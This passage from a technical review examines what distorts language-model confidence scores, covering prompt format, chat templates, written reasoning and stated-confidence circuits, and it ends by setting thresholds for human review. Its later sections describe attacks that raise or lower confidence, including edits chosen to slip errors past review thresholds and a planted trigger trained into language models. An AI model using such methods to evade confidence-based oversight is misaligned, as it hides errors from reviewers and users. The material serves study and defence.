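One computes $\ell$ for the same pair of labels, such as A and B, on every test question before and after the edit, and fits a line:

$$\ell_{\text{after}} = a\,\ell_{\text{before}} + b$$

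A slope $a$ above 1 means the edit sharpened the logits. A value of $b$ other than 0 means it favoured one label. If the points scatter widely around the line, the edit affected each question differently, and the order has probably changed. The fit should include all the questions, because choosing only those where confidence rose would bias both numbers.

### How a network can rescale its own logits

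Language models contain neurons that flatten or sharpen the output in this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) named them entropy neurons, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explained how they work.

Just before a model computes its logits, a normalization layer divides the hidden state $x$ by its standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. A matrix $W$ then turns the result into one logit per token. An entropy neuron adds a vector $v$ that points in directions $W$ almost ignores. The vector contributes next to nothing to the logits directly, but it makes the standard deviation larger, so the layer divides everything by a bigger number. Leaving out the layer's other steps,

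$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{W(x+v)}{\sigma(x+v)} \approx \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x+v)}\,z$$

An active entropy neuron shrinks all the logits by about the same factor. When the neuron becomes inactive, the logits grow and confidence rises, usually without changing the top token.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by fixing one neuron at a time at its average activity and measuring how much the model's prediction error changed, both with the normalization layer working normally and with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant removed a substantial part of the effect of six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

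The neuron they studied most closely acts as a hedge. It makes correct predictions slightly worse and confident errors less severe. In one passage, GPT-2 Small wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the error.

This evidence comes from small models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the experiments didn't involve typos or reworded prompts. It is therefore still unknown whether such edits raise confidence by making entropy neurons less active. Anyone with access to a model's weights can investigate this by recording $\sigma(x)$ at the answer position for the original and edited prompts. If the log-odds doubled and $\sigma(x)$ halved, the normalization layer is a likely cause.

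Research on sharpening predates chat models. In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common type of classifier assigns a probability near 1 to one class when inputs are far from its training data. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of these neurons divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. If we multiply an input by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$. For almost every direction, the top probability then approaches 1.

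The proof doesn't carry over to language models. Their inputs come from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can scale them up without limit, and their normalization layers limit the size of their hidden states. But the proof does show that a network's architecture can produce high confidence without any evidence to support it.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They reduced one question about a passage on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the single word "did". The model gave the same answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, so it can't have been relying much on the question.

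### Labels that the prompt favours

A prompt can make one answer more probable regardless of the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect in GPT-3, using prompts with worked examples. The model gave higher probability to labels that were frequent among the examples, to the label of the last example, and to words that are common in general.

The test in "Calibrate Before Use" replaces the question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and measures the probability the model gives each label. In one example, the prompt contained a negative film review followed by a positive one, and GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, where a neutral prompt would have given 50%.

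If this preference is the same for every question, it adds ln(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, to the log-odds of "positive". Suppose that under a neutral prompt a model labels one review positive with a confidence of 0.60 and another negative with 0.65. Under the biased prompt the confidences become 0.71 and 0.53, so the positive answer now ranks higher. The order within each label stays the same. With two labels and fixed answers, an AUROC computed separately for each label should therefore not change, while the overall AUROC can rise or fall. This makes it easy to distinguish a preference for a label from more general damage to the ranking.

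Applying the test to a surface change means putting the blank input into both versions of the prompt. If the probability of a label rises for the blank too, at least part of the rise doesn't depend on the question. Several blanks are better than one, because a chat model may respond to "N/A" with a request for the missing question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's correction, which subtracts each answer's average score, removes the same kind of preference but estimates it from real inputs.

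The blank test usually compares labels only with each other, so it can't detect when a prompt makes all short answers more probable, as in Kim and Kang's answer-slot experiment. Recording the total probability of the valid labels before and after the edit would show this increase.

Stolfo and colleagues found a mechanism that could contribute to the preference for common words. In Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data, some neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The model's output came closer to the overall token frequencies as the model became less certain. An edit that makes a question harder to read could therefore raise the score of a common wrong answer, though nobody appears to have tested this directly.

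### Chat templates

Chat software wraps each message in a template, with markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, compared outputs from five open models with the full template and with the bare request. Across nine tasks, the template made the outputs less varied in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When they asked a model for a random news item 1,024 times, the bare request produced stories on many subjects, but with the template almost all were about science.

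Most of these tasks have no single right answer. Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, is the closest to an ordinary confidence test. The table gives the average distance in meaning between ten replies to the same question, as measured by a separate language model.

| Model | With template | Bare request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.156 | 0.212 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.425 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.120 | 0.215 |
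| Mistral 7B | 0.224 | 0.428 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.190 | 0.317 |

In all five models, the replies were more alike with the template, which could raise sample agreement. If nine of ten samples agree when the template is used and six when it is not, the score rises by 0.3, and the whole increase is unjustified unless accuracy also rises. However, the distances between replies also reflect differences in phrasing, and a chat model without its template may drift off the subject, which would make its replies look more varied.

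Yun and colleagues also tried two intermediate formats. Replacing the markers with invented ones increased variety only a little. Plain role names such as "user" and "assistant" gave more variety than the full template but clearly less than the bare request. The models therefore seem to respond to the layout of a conversation as well as to the exact markers from their training. Entropy early in the reply was also lower with the template, which suggests the model settles on a direction sooner.

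The results don't measure calibration or how well confidence ranks answers. To measure these, one can sample about ten answers to each question with and without the template and compare agreement and accuracy. Accuracy matters because a model can do worse at its task without the template. When Yun and colleagues trained a model on different formats, it did worse at mathematics and instruction-following if the format in use differed from the one in training. Its performance on factual questions hardly changed.

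### An answer already in the context

Some attention heads in language models, called induction heads, search the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. An answer that has already appeared in the context is therefore easier to predict, whether or not it is right.

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied Pythia models that had fallen into loops, repeating the same phrase. With each repetition, the probability of the next token in the loop rose and entropy fell. Confidence was high from the start when the loop had developed out of ordinary text, but started low and climbed quickly when the prompt presented the phrase twice. The attention heads active in the two cases only partly overlapped, so an intervention that stops one kind of repetition may not stop the other.

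Entropy neurons partly counteract this rise. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. When they capped one entropy neuron's activation during the copy at its average over the original passage, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became much more confident.

Written reasoning causes a similar problem because it usually reaches a conclusion before the final answer begins. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured the effect in open models that answer questions about images. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), a measure of ranking that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures and charts.

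| Condition | Accuracy | Token confidence: ECE | Token confidence: PRR | Sample agreement: PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.214 | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompt asks for reasoning | 70.4% | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Version trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.189 | 0.011 | 0.767 |

Reasoning improved accuracy but removed most of token confidence's ability to rank answers. In the version trained to reason, token confidence ranked them no better than chance. ECE barely changed, so checking calibration alone would not have revealed the loss. Sample agreement ranked answers much better with reasoning, because the model reasons afresh for each sample and can reach a different conclusion. But on a set of pet photographs, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, sample agreement's PRR fell from 0.525 to 0.264.

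Welch and colleagues tested whether confidence rose because the reasoning contained the answer. For 3,900 answers to general-knowledge questions about images, they masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning, then scored the same final answer again.

| Reasoning in the context | PRR of token confidence |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.141 |
| Random words masked | 0.210 |
| Mentions of the answer masked | 0.475 |

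Masking the mentions brought PRR for these same answers close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without reasoning. The method worked less well on MathVista, where masking the answer raised PRR only from 0.115 to 0.200 and masking random words lowered it to −0.032. A mathematical derivation may depend on the words and numbers that the mask removes, and it can imply an answer without mentioning it.

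During the reasoning, confidence grew at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers, which is why the extra confidence is uninformative. An equal rise for every answer would have preserved the ranking, however. The ranking got worse because confidence rose more for some answers than others, for reasons unrelated to correctness. Even among wrong answers, those that the reasoning mentioned more often had higher token confidence. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning does not explain the rise.

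In a small test with 200 MathVista questions, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer, then do so again with its earlier output still in context. After one extra round, the probability of the answer was close to 1. They report that the model had become more likely to repeat itself but no more accurate, though they give no accuracy figures.

When a model is asked to double-check its work in the same conversation, its confidence can rise to near-certainty without any new evidence. The simplest way to test for this is to ask again in a new conversation without the earlier answer. If the context has to stay, one can mask the answer wherever it appears and compare the result with that of random masking, as Welch and colleagues did. Masking also works for retrieved passages, which may repeat an answer several times.

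### Stated confidence follows the committed answer

Stated confidence has its own causes, because the model has to produce a number after it has answered. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that produces this number. A circuit is a small set of network parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. They had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured the tendency towards a high rating as the average logit of several high numbers minus the average logit of several low ones.

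They then replaced the model's wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and traced which parts of the network changed the rating. These parts were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same for all three sets of questions. In the four combinations of model and dataset where they tested this, removing the 3,000 most important of the more than half a million connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the tendency towards high ratings.

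Another test on Qwen2.5-3B shows what this circuit responds to. In one example, the model has answered "architect" to a question about Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in the logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

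Every replacement lowered the tendency towards a high rating by about the same amount, even when it corrected the answer. The ratings in these cases depended on whether the model had chosen the answer, and hardly at all on whether the answer was right.

However, Zhao and colleagues studied only atypical questions, where inserting the right answer had sharply reduced confidence. On questions where the right answer raised confidence, the ten most important parts of the network were entirely different. The results therefore describe one source of overconfidence but don't show how common it is. Changing the confidence question to "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" cut the effect of the replacement by about half.

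Changing the activity of the circuit's ten main parts confirmed that they affect the level of stated confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the best setting reduced Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC, so the effect on ranking is unknown. If the circuit adds about the same amount of confidence to every answer the model has chosen, it mainly changes the level of confidence. It would also change the ranking in a system that asks a model to compare its own answers with answers from elsewhere.

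The replacement test requires no access to the model's internals. The tester edits the conversation so that the model appears to have given the right answer, a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase, and asks for its confidence each time. If confidence falls by a similar amount in all three cases, the rating reflects commitment to the original answer. If confidence falls much less for the right answer, the rating contains at least some information about correctness.

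### Phrases in the reasoning

Particular phrases might also affect confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had seven open models reason through 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to the reasoning and used the probability of the chosen option, a form of token confidence, as the confidence score. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each sequence of one to five words was associated with higher or lower confidence. They found many of the same phrases when the models instead rated each option from 1 to 10.

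For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason, the phrases "looking options", "options hmm let" and "correct answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, while "really stuck" and "perhaps" were associated with lower confidence. (The analysis removed common words such as "at" and "the".) The association of "hmm" and "wait" with higher confidence is surprising, since a person who writes them is usually having doubts. "Pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream" were also associated with lower confidence, most likely because they occur in hard mathematics problems. A regression can't separate the effect of a phrase from the effect of the question that prompted it.

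Ozaki and colleagues therefore told the models either to avoid the phrases linked to high confidence or to use them. Each table cell gives the values for no instruction, avoiding the phrases and using them, in that order.

| Model | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.334 / 0.318 / 0.312 | 0.627 / 0.630 / 0.616 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 0.198 / 0.166 / 0.167 | 0.759 / 0.826 / 0.815 |
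| Nemotron 8B | 0.415 / 0.334 / 0.409 | 0.510 / 0.553 / 0.496 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199 / 0.194 / 0.209 | 0.795 / 0.734 / 0.714 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.191 / 0.191 / 0.197 | 0.783 / 0.795 / 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.329 / 0.205 / 0.245 | 0.274 / 0.501 / 0.297 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 / 0.128 / 0.132 | 0.660 / 0.654 / 0.245 |

Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in six of the seven models, which fits the idea that they inflate confidence. But if they do, using them should have raised ECE, and it lowered ECE in five models. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that using the phrases made the models more overconfident, but these figures don't support that conclusion. They also found that average confidence was nearly the same under all three prompts when the reasoning was of similar length, so the instructions may have affected accuracy more than confidence. The figures for Qwen2.5 72B are doubtful because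 its accuracy was only 27% on questions with four or five options, which is close to guessing and suggests that the software misread many of its answers.

The evidence on ranking is also mixed. AUROC rose in six of the seven models when they avoided the phrases. But when the phrases came from three of the datasets and the test used the other two, AUROC fell in three of the five models tested. Without any instruction, the five reasoning models had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.60. This result, on plain-text questions, agrees with Welch and colleagues' finding that token confidence ranks answers poorly after written reasoning.

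A cleaner test would delete only the suspect phrases, leave the answer and the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and measure the answer's probability again. Deleting the same number of random words from other copies would show how much of the change comes from damage to the text. If removing "wait" or "hmm" lowers confidence more than the random deletions do, the phrase itself has an effect. Comparing AUROC before and after the deletion shows whether the phrase also changes how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

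## Testing against changes chosen to mislead

In the tests so far, researchers made edits at random or applied the same edit to every question. An attacker can instead try many edits and keep the one that moves the score most. Suppose one edit in a thousand raises the confidence in a wrong answer by 0.30 and the rest do nothing. The average shift is 0.0003, and a test with ten random edits per question would include the harmful one only about 1% of the time, while an attacker who can try all thousand will always find it.

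*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) compared random and chosen changes by adding words about uncertainty to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Random words lowered the average stated confidence of Llama 3 8B by 0.3 points, while words that a search program picked for their effect lowered it by 10.3 points. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.8 and 1.6. The random test was therefore a fair guide to the effect of chosen words on GPT-3.5, but a very poor one for Llama 3 8B.

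### The worst-case problem

Let $c(x)$ be the confidence score for an input $x$, and let $E(x)$ be the set of edited versions that the tester allows. The worst cases in the two directions are

$$c_{\max}(x) = \max_{x' \in E(x)} c(x'), \qquad c_{\min}(x) = \min_{x' \in E(x)} c(x')$$

For images, $E(x)$ usually contains every version in which no pixel changes by more than a small limit $\epsilon$. A common limit is 8/255, which is eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For text, $E(x)$ might allow a few typos and synonyms as long as a similarity measure stays above a cutoff. Checking that the edits preserve meaning matters even more here than in a random test, because a search for low confidence is likely to select edits that make the question harder to understand.

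The tester can also require the predicted label to stay the same, $\hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x)$. As in the fixed-answer design, any loss of calibration then comes from the confidence score, and a user who looks only at the answers will not notice it. Without this condition, the tester has to report changed answers alongside changed scores.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) distinguish overconfidence attacks, which lower a model's uncertainty, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it. The first kind can get an error past a confidence threshold, and the second can send reviewers many cases that didn't need review. If a system uses confidence to decide which queries to pass to a stronger model, an attacker can make it keep hard queries or pass on easy ones.

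A failed search doesn't prove that no harmful edit exists. Test results should therefore include the number of attempts and the attacker's level of access, since an attacker who can inspect the model's weights can search far more efficiently than one who sees only its outputs.

### Attacks on image classifiers

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, put this kind of edit to good use. It moves each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the top probability:

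$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x)\bigr)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows whether increasing each pixel's value raises or lowers the probability of the predicted label $\hat{y}$. Changing the pixels to raise that probability tends to increase confidence more for images that resemble the training data than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart. The same change can also raise confidence in a wrong prediction.

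Around the same time, other researchers hoped that high uncertainty would reveal manipulated images. Ledda and colleagues describe one such defence that rejected 96% of manipulated images and only 1% of ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner then built manipulated images that also kept the uncertainty low, and 98% of them got past the defence, although the changes had to be large.

Ledda and colleagues attacked only the uncertainty, without trying to cause errors. They had full access to the classifiers and measured uncertainty as the disagreement between several predictions for one image. The predictions came either from five separately trained networks (an ensemble) or from one network with random parts switched off each time (dropout). Their most effective attack pushed all the predictions towards the label the classifier already favoured. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the variance fell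 to about $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout and about $10^{-6}$ for the ensemble, which had started at a similar level. Accuracy did not fall. The ensemble was the most vulnerable to the attack, even though ensembles have a reputation for reliable uncertainty.

The attack also damaged the ranking. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 images from the classifier's own categories with 900 from a different dataset and altered only the unfamiliar ones. When the changes were large enough, the system rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones. They tested only the overconfidence attack and left underconfidence attacks to later work.

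Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested both raising and lowering confidence while keeping the predicted label fixed. Their main attacks needed only the classifier's output probabilities. The table gives results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, for a ResNet-50 (accuracy 0.881) and a vision transformer (accuracy 0.935).

| Attack | ResNet-50: mean confidence | ResNet-50: ECE | Transformer: mean confidence | Transformer: ECE |
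|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Raise every score | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Lower every score | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Raise wrong answers, lower right ones | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
| Move each score to a random target | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

Raising every score is dangerous in a way that ECE doesn't measure. The attack looks almost harmless in this table, and it even improved the transformer's ECE. Across two models and three datasets, ECE fell in four of the six combinations, exactly those in which the model had been underconfident before the attack. However, the ResNet's mean confidence is 0.996, only 0.004 below certainty, so at most 4% of its answers can have a score below 0.9. Since 11.9% of its answers are wrong, at least 66% of the errors would pass a threshold of 0.9.

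The attack that raises wrong answers and lowers right ones does the most damage, but the attacker has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv had used the same strategy in 2021 to undermine classifiers that can decline to answer. With the label fixed, the top probability among $K$ categories can't fall below $1/K$. In the extreme case, every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every right answer has $1/K$, so for accuracy $a$

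$$\text{ECE} = (1-a)\cdot 1 + a\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{a}{K}$$

For the ResNet, this limit is 0.991, and the attack reached 0.606. At the limit, AUROC would be 0 because every error would rank above every right answer.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images that the ResNet scored at about 0.90, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to bring the score down to 0.78 and 36.5 to bring it up to 0.99. Much of the difference arises because the rise is a larger change in log-odds (2.4, compared with 0.9 for the fall). A score that is already high is therefore harder to raise, but it also needs a smaller increase to clear a strict threshold.

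Software that detects ordinary attacks often missed these. One detector, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in an image, was right 98% of the time on CIFAR-100 when the attack aimed to change the label. When the attack aimed only to raise confidence, the detector was right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. It was right 90% of the time against a version of the overconfidence attack that used full access to the model.

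### Planted triggers in language models

An attacker who can train a model, or supply one that others download, can make it react to a trigger, a feature of the prompt chosen in advance, instead of searching for an edit for each question. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained four open language models this way, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with the trigger. The training pushed the option probabilities towards equality when the trigger was present, while a second objective aimed to keep the top answer the same.

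This attack lowers confidence. With six options, a fully successful trigger would bring the top probability down to about 0.17, and a system with almost any confidence threshold would withhold the answer. Uncertainty rose on every test question in three models and on 97.2% in the fourth, Yi-34B, but Zeng and colleagues counted any increase as a success, so these rates don't show how far confidence fell. In new settings, the success rate stayed high in three models but fell in Mistral 7B, to 76.8% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and 57.2% on medical questions.

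Random testing is unlikely to uncover such a trigger because the model behaves normally without it. One trigger only slightly reworded the answer slot, which a developer might well consider a harmless formatting choice. The trigger's effect was also hard to remove. In Mistral, further training on 2,000 clean questions left the success rate at 100%, and deleting words that made the prompt look unnatural left it at 98%. Setting the smallest 20% of parameters to zero reduced the rate to 76.8%.

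### Stated confidence under attack

Obadinma and Zhu extended the work on calibration attacks to stated confidence. They used 200 questions each from a set on medicine, a set on common misconceptions and a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The attacker could query the model but not inspect it. For each question, a program tried edits that passed a similarity check and searched for the one that produced the lowest stated confidence.

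All of these attacks were designed to lower confidence. The table gives averages over the question sets and over several ways of asking for confidence. The last two columns give the shares of originally right and originally wrong answers that changed.

| Model and edits | Fall in mean confidence (points) | Questions where confidence fell | Average fall on those questions | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
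|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, synonyms | 5.8 | 29% | 18.5 | 22% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, words replaced, swapped or removed | 7.6 | 43% | 17.6 | 42% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B, words replaced, swapped or removed | 4.7 | 33% | 13.2 | 27% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, words replaced, swapped or removed | 4.8 | 38% | 11.1 | 13% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, typos and synonyms | 6.6 | 47% | 11.9 | 25% | 58% |

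The average fall is small because confidence didn't fall on most questions. Where it did, it usually fell by 11 to 19 points, enough to lower confidence from 0.90 to below 0.80. Some of these falls may be justified, since removing or swapping words can make a question less clear even if the text passes a similarity check.

The changed answers are arguably more troubling than the lower scores. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step about common misconceptions, replacing, swapping or removing words lowered its confidence on only 22% of the questions but changed more than 85% of its answers. In a test on film reviews, edits designed to change the answer reduced accuracy but moved stated confidence by at most 5%. Even when Obadinma and Zhu removed most of a question's words, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer may therefore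 only need to change the answer, because stated confidence often stays high anyway.

Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise confidence because they considered the models' scores already too high to leave much room. That is true of the simplest prompt, with which GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of about 95%. It is less true of a prompt that asked for a confidence rating at every step, where the overall rating averaged 58% to 70% on two of the three question sets. How far an attacker could raise those scores is still unknown, as it is for current reasoning models, which postdate the study.

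Rewriting a prompt to defend against attacks can itself change the model's confidence score. Obadinma and Zhu had a language model paraphrase each question before Llama 3 8B answered it. This changed the stated confidence on 34% to 92% of unattacked questions, depending on the question set and prompt, and did little to undo the attacks. A filter for unnatural text missed most of the attacks that had lowered confidence.

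### Adversarial training

The best-known defence makes the search part of the training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in E(x)} L\bigl(f_\theta(x'), y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, an attack searches the permitted versions of $x$ for the one with the largest loss $L$. The loss is high when the model $f_\theta$ gives $y$ a low probability. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on that version.

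Adversarial training is meant to prevent wrong labels, but Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that it also protects the confidence score. They measure the uncertainty span, the distance between the lowest and highest uncertainty an attacker can produce for one image. Adversarial training makes the model less confident in general, and according to their analysis it also narrows this span. They support this with tests of publicly available robust models on two image datasets.

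The defences that Obadinma and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 show that narrowing the range of confidence scores can have drawbacks. The attack in this table raised the model's confidence in wrong answers and lowered it in right ones.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
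| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Leading robust model (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.248 |

The leading robust model had the smallest change in ECE, but it was poorly calibrated even before the attack and got nearly a third of the images wrong. It also has a different architecture from the ResNet-50 in the other rows, so the comparison is rough. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, improved calibration on ordinary images but did not protect against the attack.

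Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling to counter these attacks. It moves low scores into a narrow range of high ones, on the assumption that the model is usually right. This lowers ECE for any accurate model, but it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones because it keeps the scores in the same order. Errors that the attack has ranked above right answers stay above them.

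### Training the score as well as the label

Adversarial training can also make the ranking worse. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 attacked images right, and 45 of those right answers clear its threshold, along with 5 errors. Model B gets 60 right, and 48 of those clear its threshold, along with 12 errors. B is more accurate under attack, but 20% of the answers it releases are wrong, compared with 10% for A. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found that several leading methods of adversarial training for image classifiers improved accuracy under attack but worsened the ranking of errors.

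In their alternative, evidential adversarial training, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class. With $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ and $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$. For three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and no evidence gives each class a probability of one third. During training, each image is altered to distort the evidence as much as possible, rather than to make a label change most likely. The training objective rewards correct answers on clean images and penalizes differences between the evidence for clean and attacked images.

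Sournac and colleagues prove that if an edit changes every $\ln \alpha_k$ by at most $\rho$, each class probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, that factor is 1.22, so a probability of 0.60 can rise no higher than 0.73. Stable evidence therefore leads to stable confidence, but training only encourages a small $\rho$ and doesn't guarantee it for a new image. In their benchmark, the method achieved a better combination of accuracy and error ranking than earlier forms of adversarial training. The system withholds an answer when the entropy of the class probabilities is too high. The total evidence $S$ affects that decision only through those probabilities, so multiplying every $\alpha_k$ by ten would leave the entropy unchanged.

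### Certified bounds

Certification replaces the search with a proof that no permitted edit can move the score beyond a stated limit. The usual method for images is randomized smoothing, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the model's confidence over them. Let $\bar{c}$ be that average for one label, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $r$ the largest permitted edit, measured as the straight-line distance between the two images. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the average confidence $\bar{c}'$ after any such edit satisfies

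$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{c}) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \le \bar{c}' \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{c}) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

With an average confidence of 0.80 and edits up to half the size of $\sigma$, the score must stay between 0.63 and 0.91. This attacker could not push the score past a threshold of 0.95, but might push it past 0.85. More noise gives tighter limits but makes the images harder to classify, and averaging over many copies multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

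In 2020, Kumar and colleagues developed certificates for the confidence of single predictions. In 2023, Emde and colleagues extended the approach to calibration, bounding the worst calibration error that an attacker could cause over a set of predictions. Such a bound covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the permitted distance. Obadinma and colleagues found that their attacks did not significantly change the certified lower limits on confidence but did affect the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

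Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words, so these certificates don't carry over to typos or paraphrases. For a short list of edits, though, one can test every combination. For example, four wordings of the instruction and the 24 orders of four answer options make 96 prompts. If the score is deterministic and stays on the same side of the threshold in all 96, no combination of those wordings and orders can change the decision for that question.

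## Setting a threshold for abstaining, monitoring or asking a person

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, of which 600 are easy and 400 are hard. It gives each easy answer a confidence score of 0.90 and each hard answer a score of 0.60, and it gets 95% of the easy questions and half of the hard ones right. Answers that score at least 0.80 go straight to the user, and the rest go to a person for review. The user therefore receives the 600 easy answers, of which 30 are wrong, so selective risk is 5%.

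A developer then changes the prompt's format. The answers stay the same, but half of the answers to hard questions now score 0.85. The last column of the table shows what would happen if those scores rose to 0.95 instead.

| | Old format | Half of the hard answers rise to 0.85 | Half of the hard answers rise to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers released | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| Errors among them | 30 | 130 | 130 |
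| Selective risk | 5% | 16.25% | 16.25% |
| Cases a person sees | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Mean confidence | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Lowest selective risk at any threshold | 5% | 5% | 16.25% |

The error rate among released answers has more than tripled, but an accuracy check would miss this because overall accuracy is still 77%. Average confidence is up and the reviewers have half as much to do, both of which would look like good news on a typical dashboard. But the reviewers now see only 100 of the 230 errors, down from 200.

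If the hard answers' scores rise to 0.85, those answers still rank below the easy ones, and a new threshold of 0.88 restores the original 600 answers and 30 errors. If the scores rise to 0.95, the hard answers outrank the easy ones. A threshold above 0.90 then releases only 200 answers, half of them wrong, and any lower threshold lets through at least 130 errors. In that case, the developer has to undo the format change or repair the score.

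Telling the two cases apart requires answers in the new format that have been marked right or wrong. Coverage can be measured without marking, and a jump from 60% to 80% right after a format change is reason enough to mark some answers.

### Models that decide for themselves when to abstain

Many systems have no numerical threshold. The prompt tells the model to decline if it is unsure, and the developer hopes it will. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to decline. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its token confidence, rescaled to match accuracy. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had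 one.

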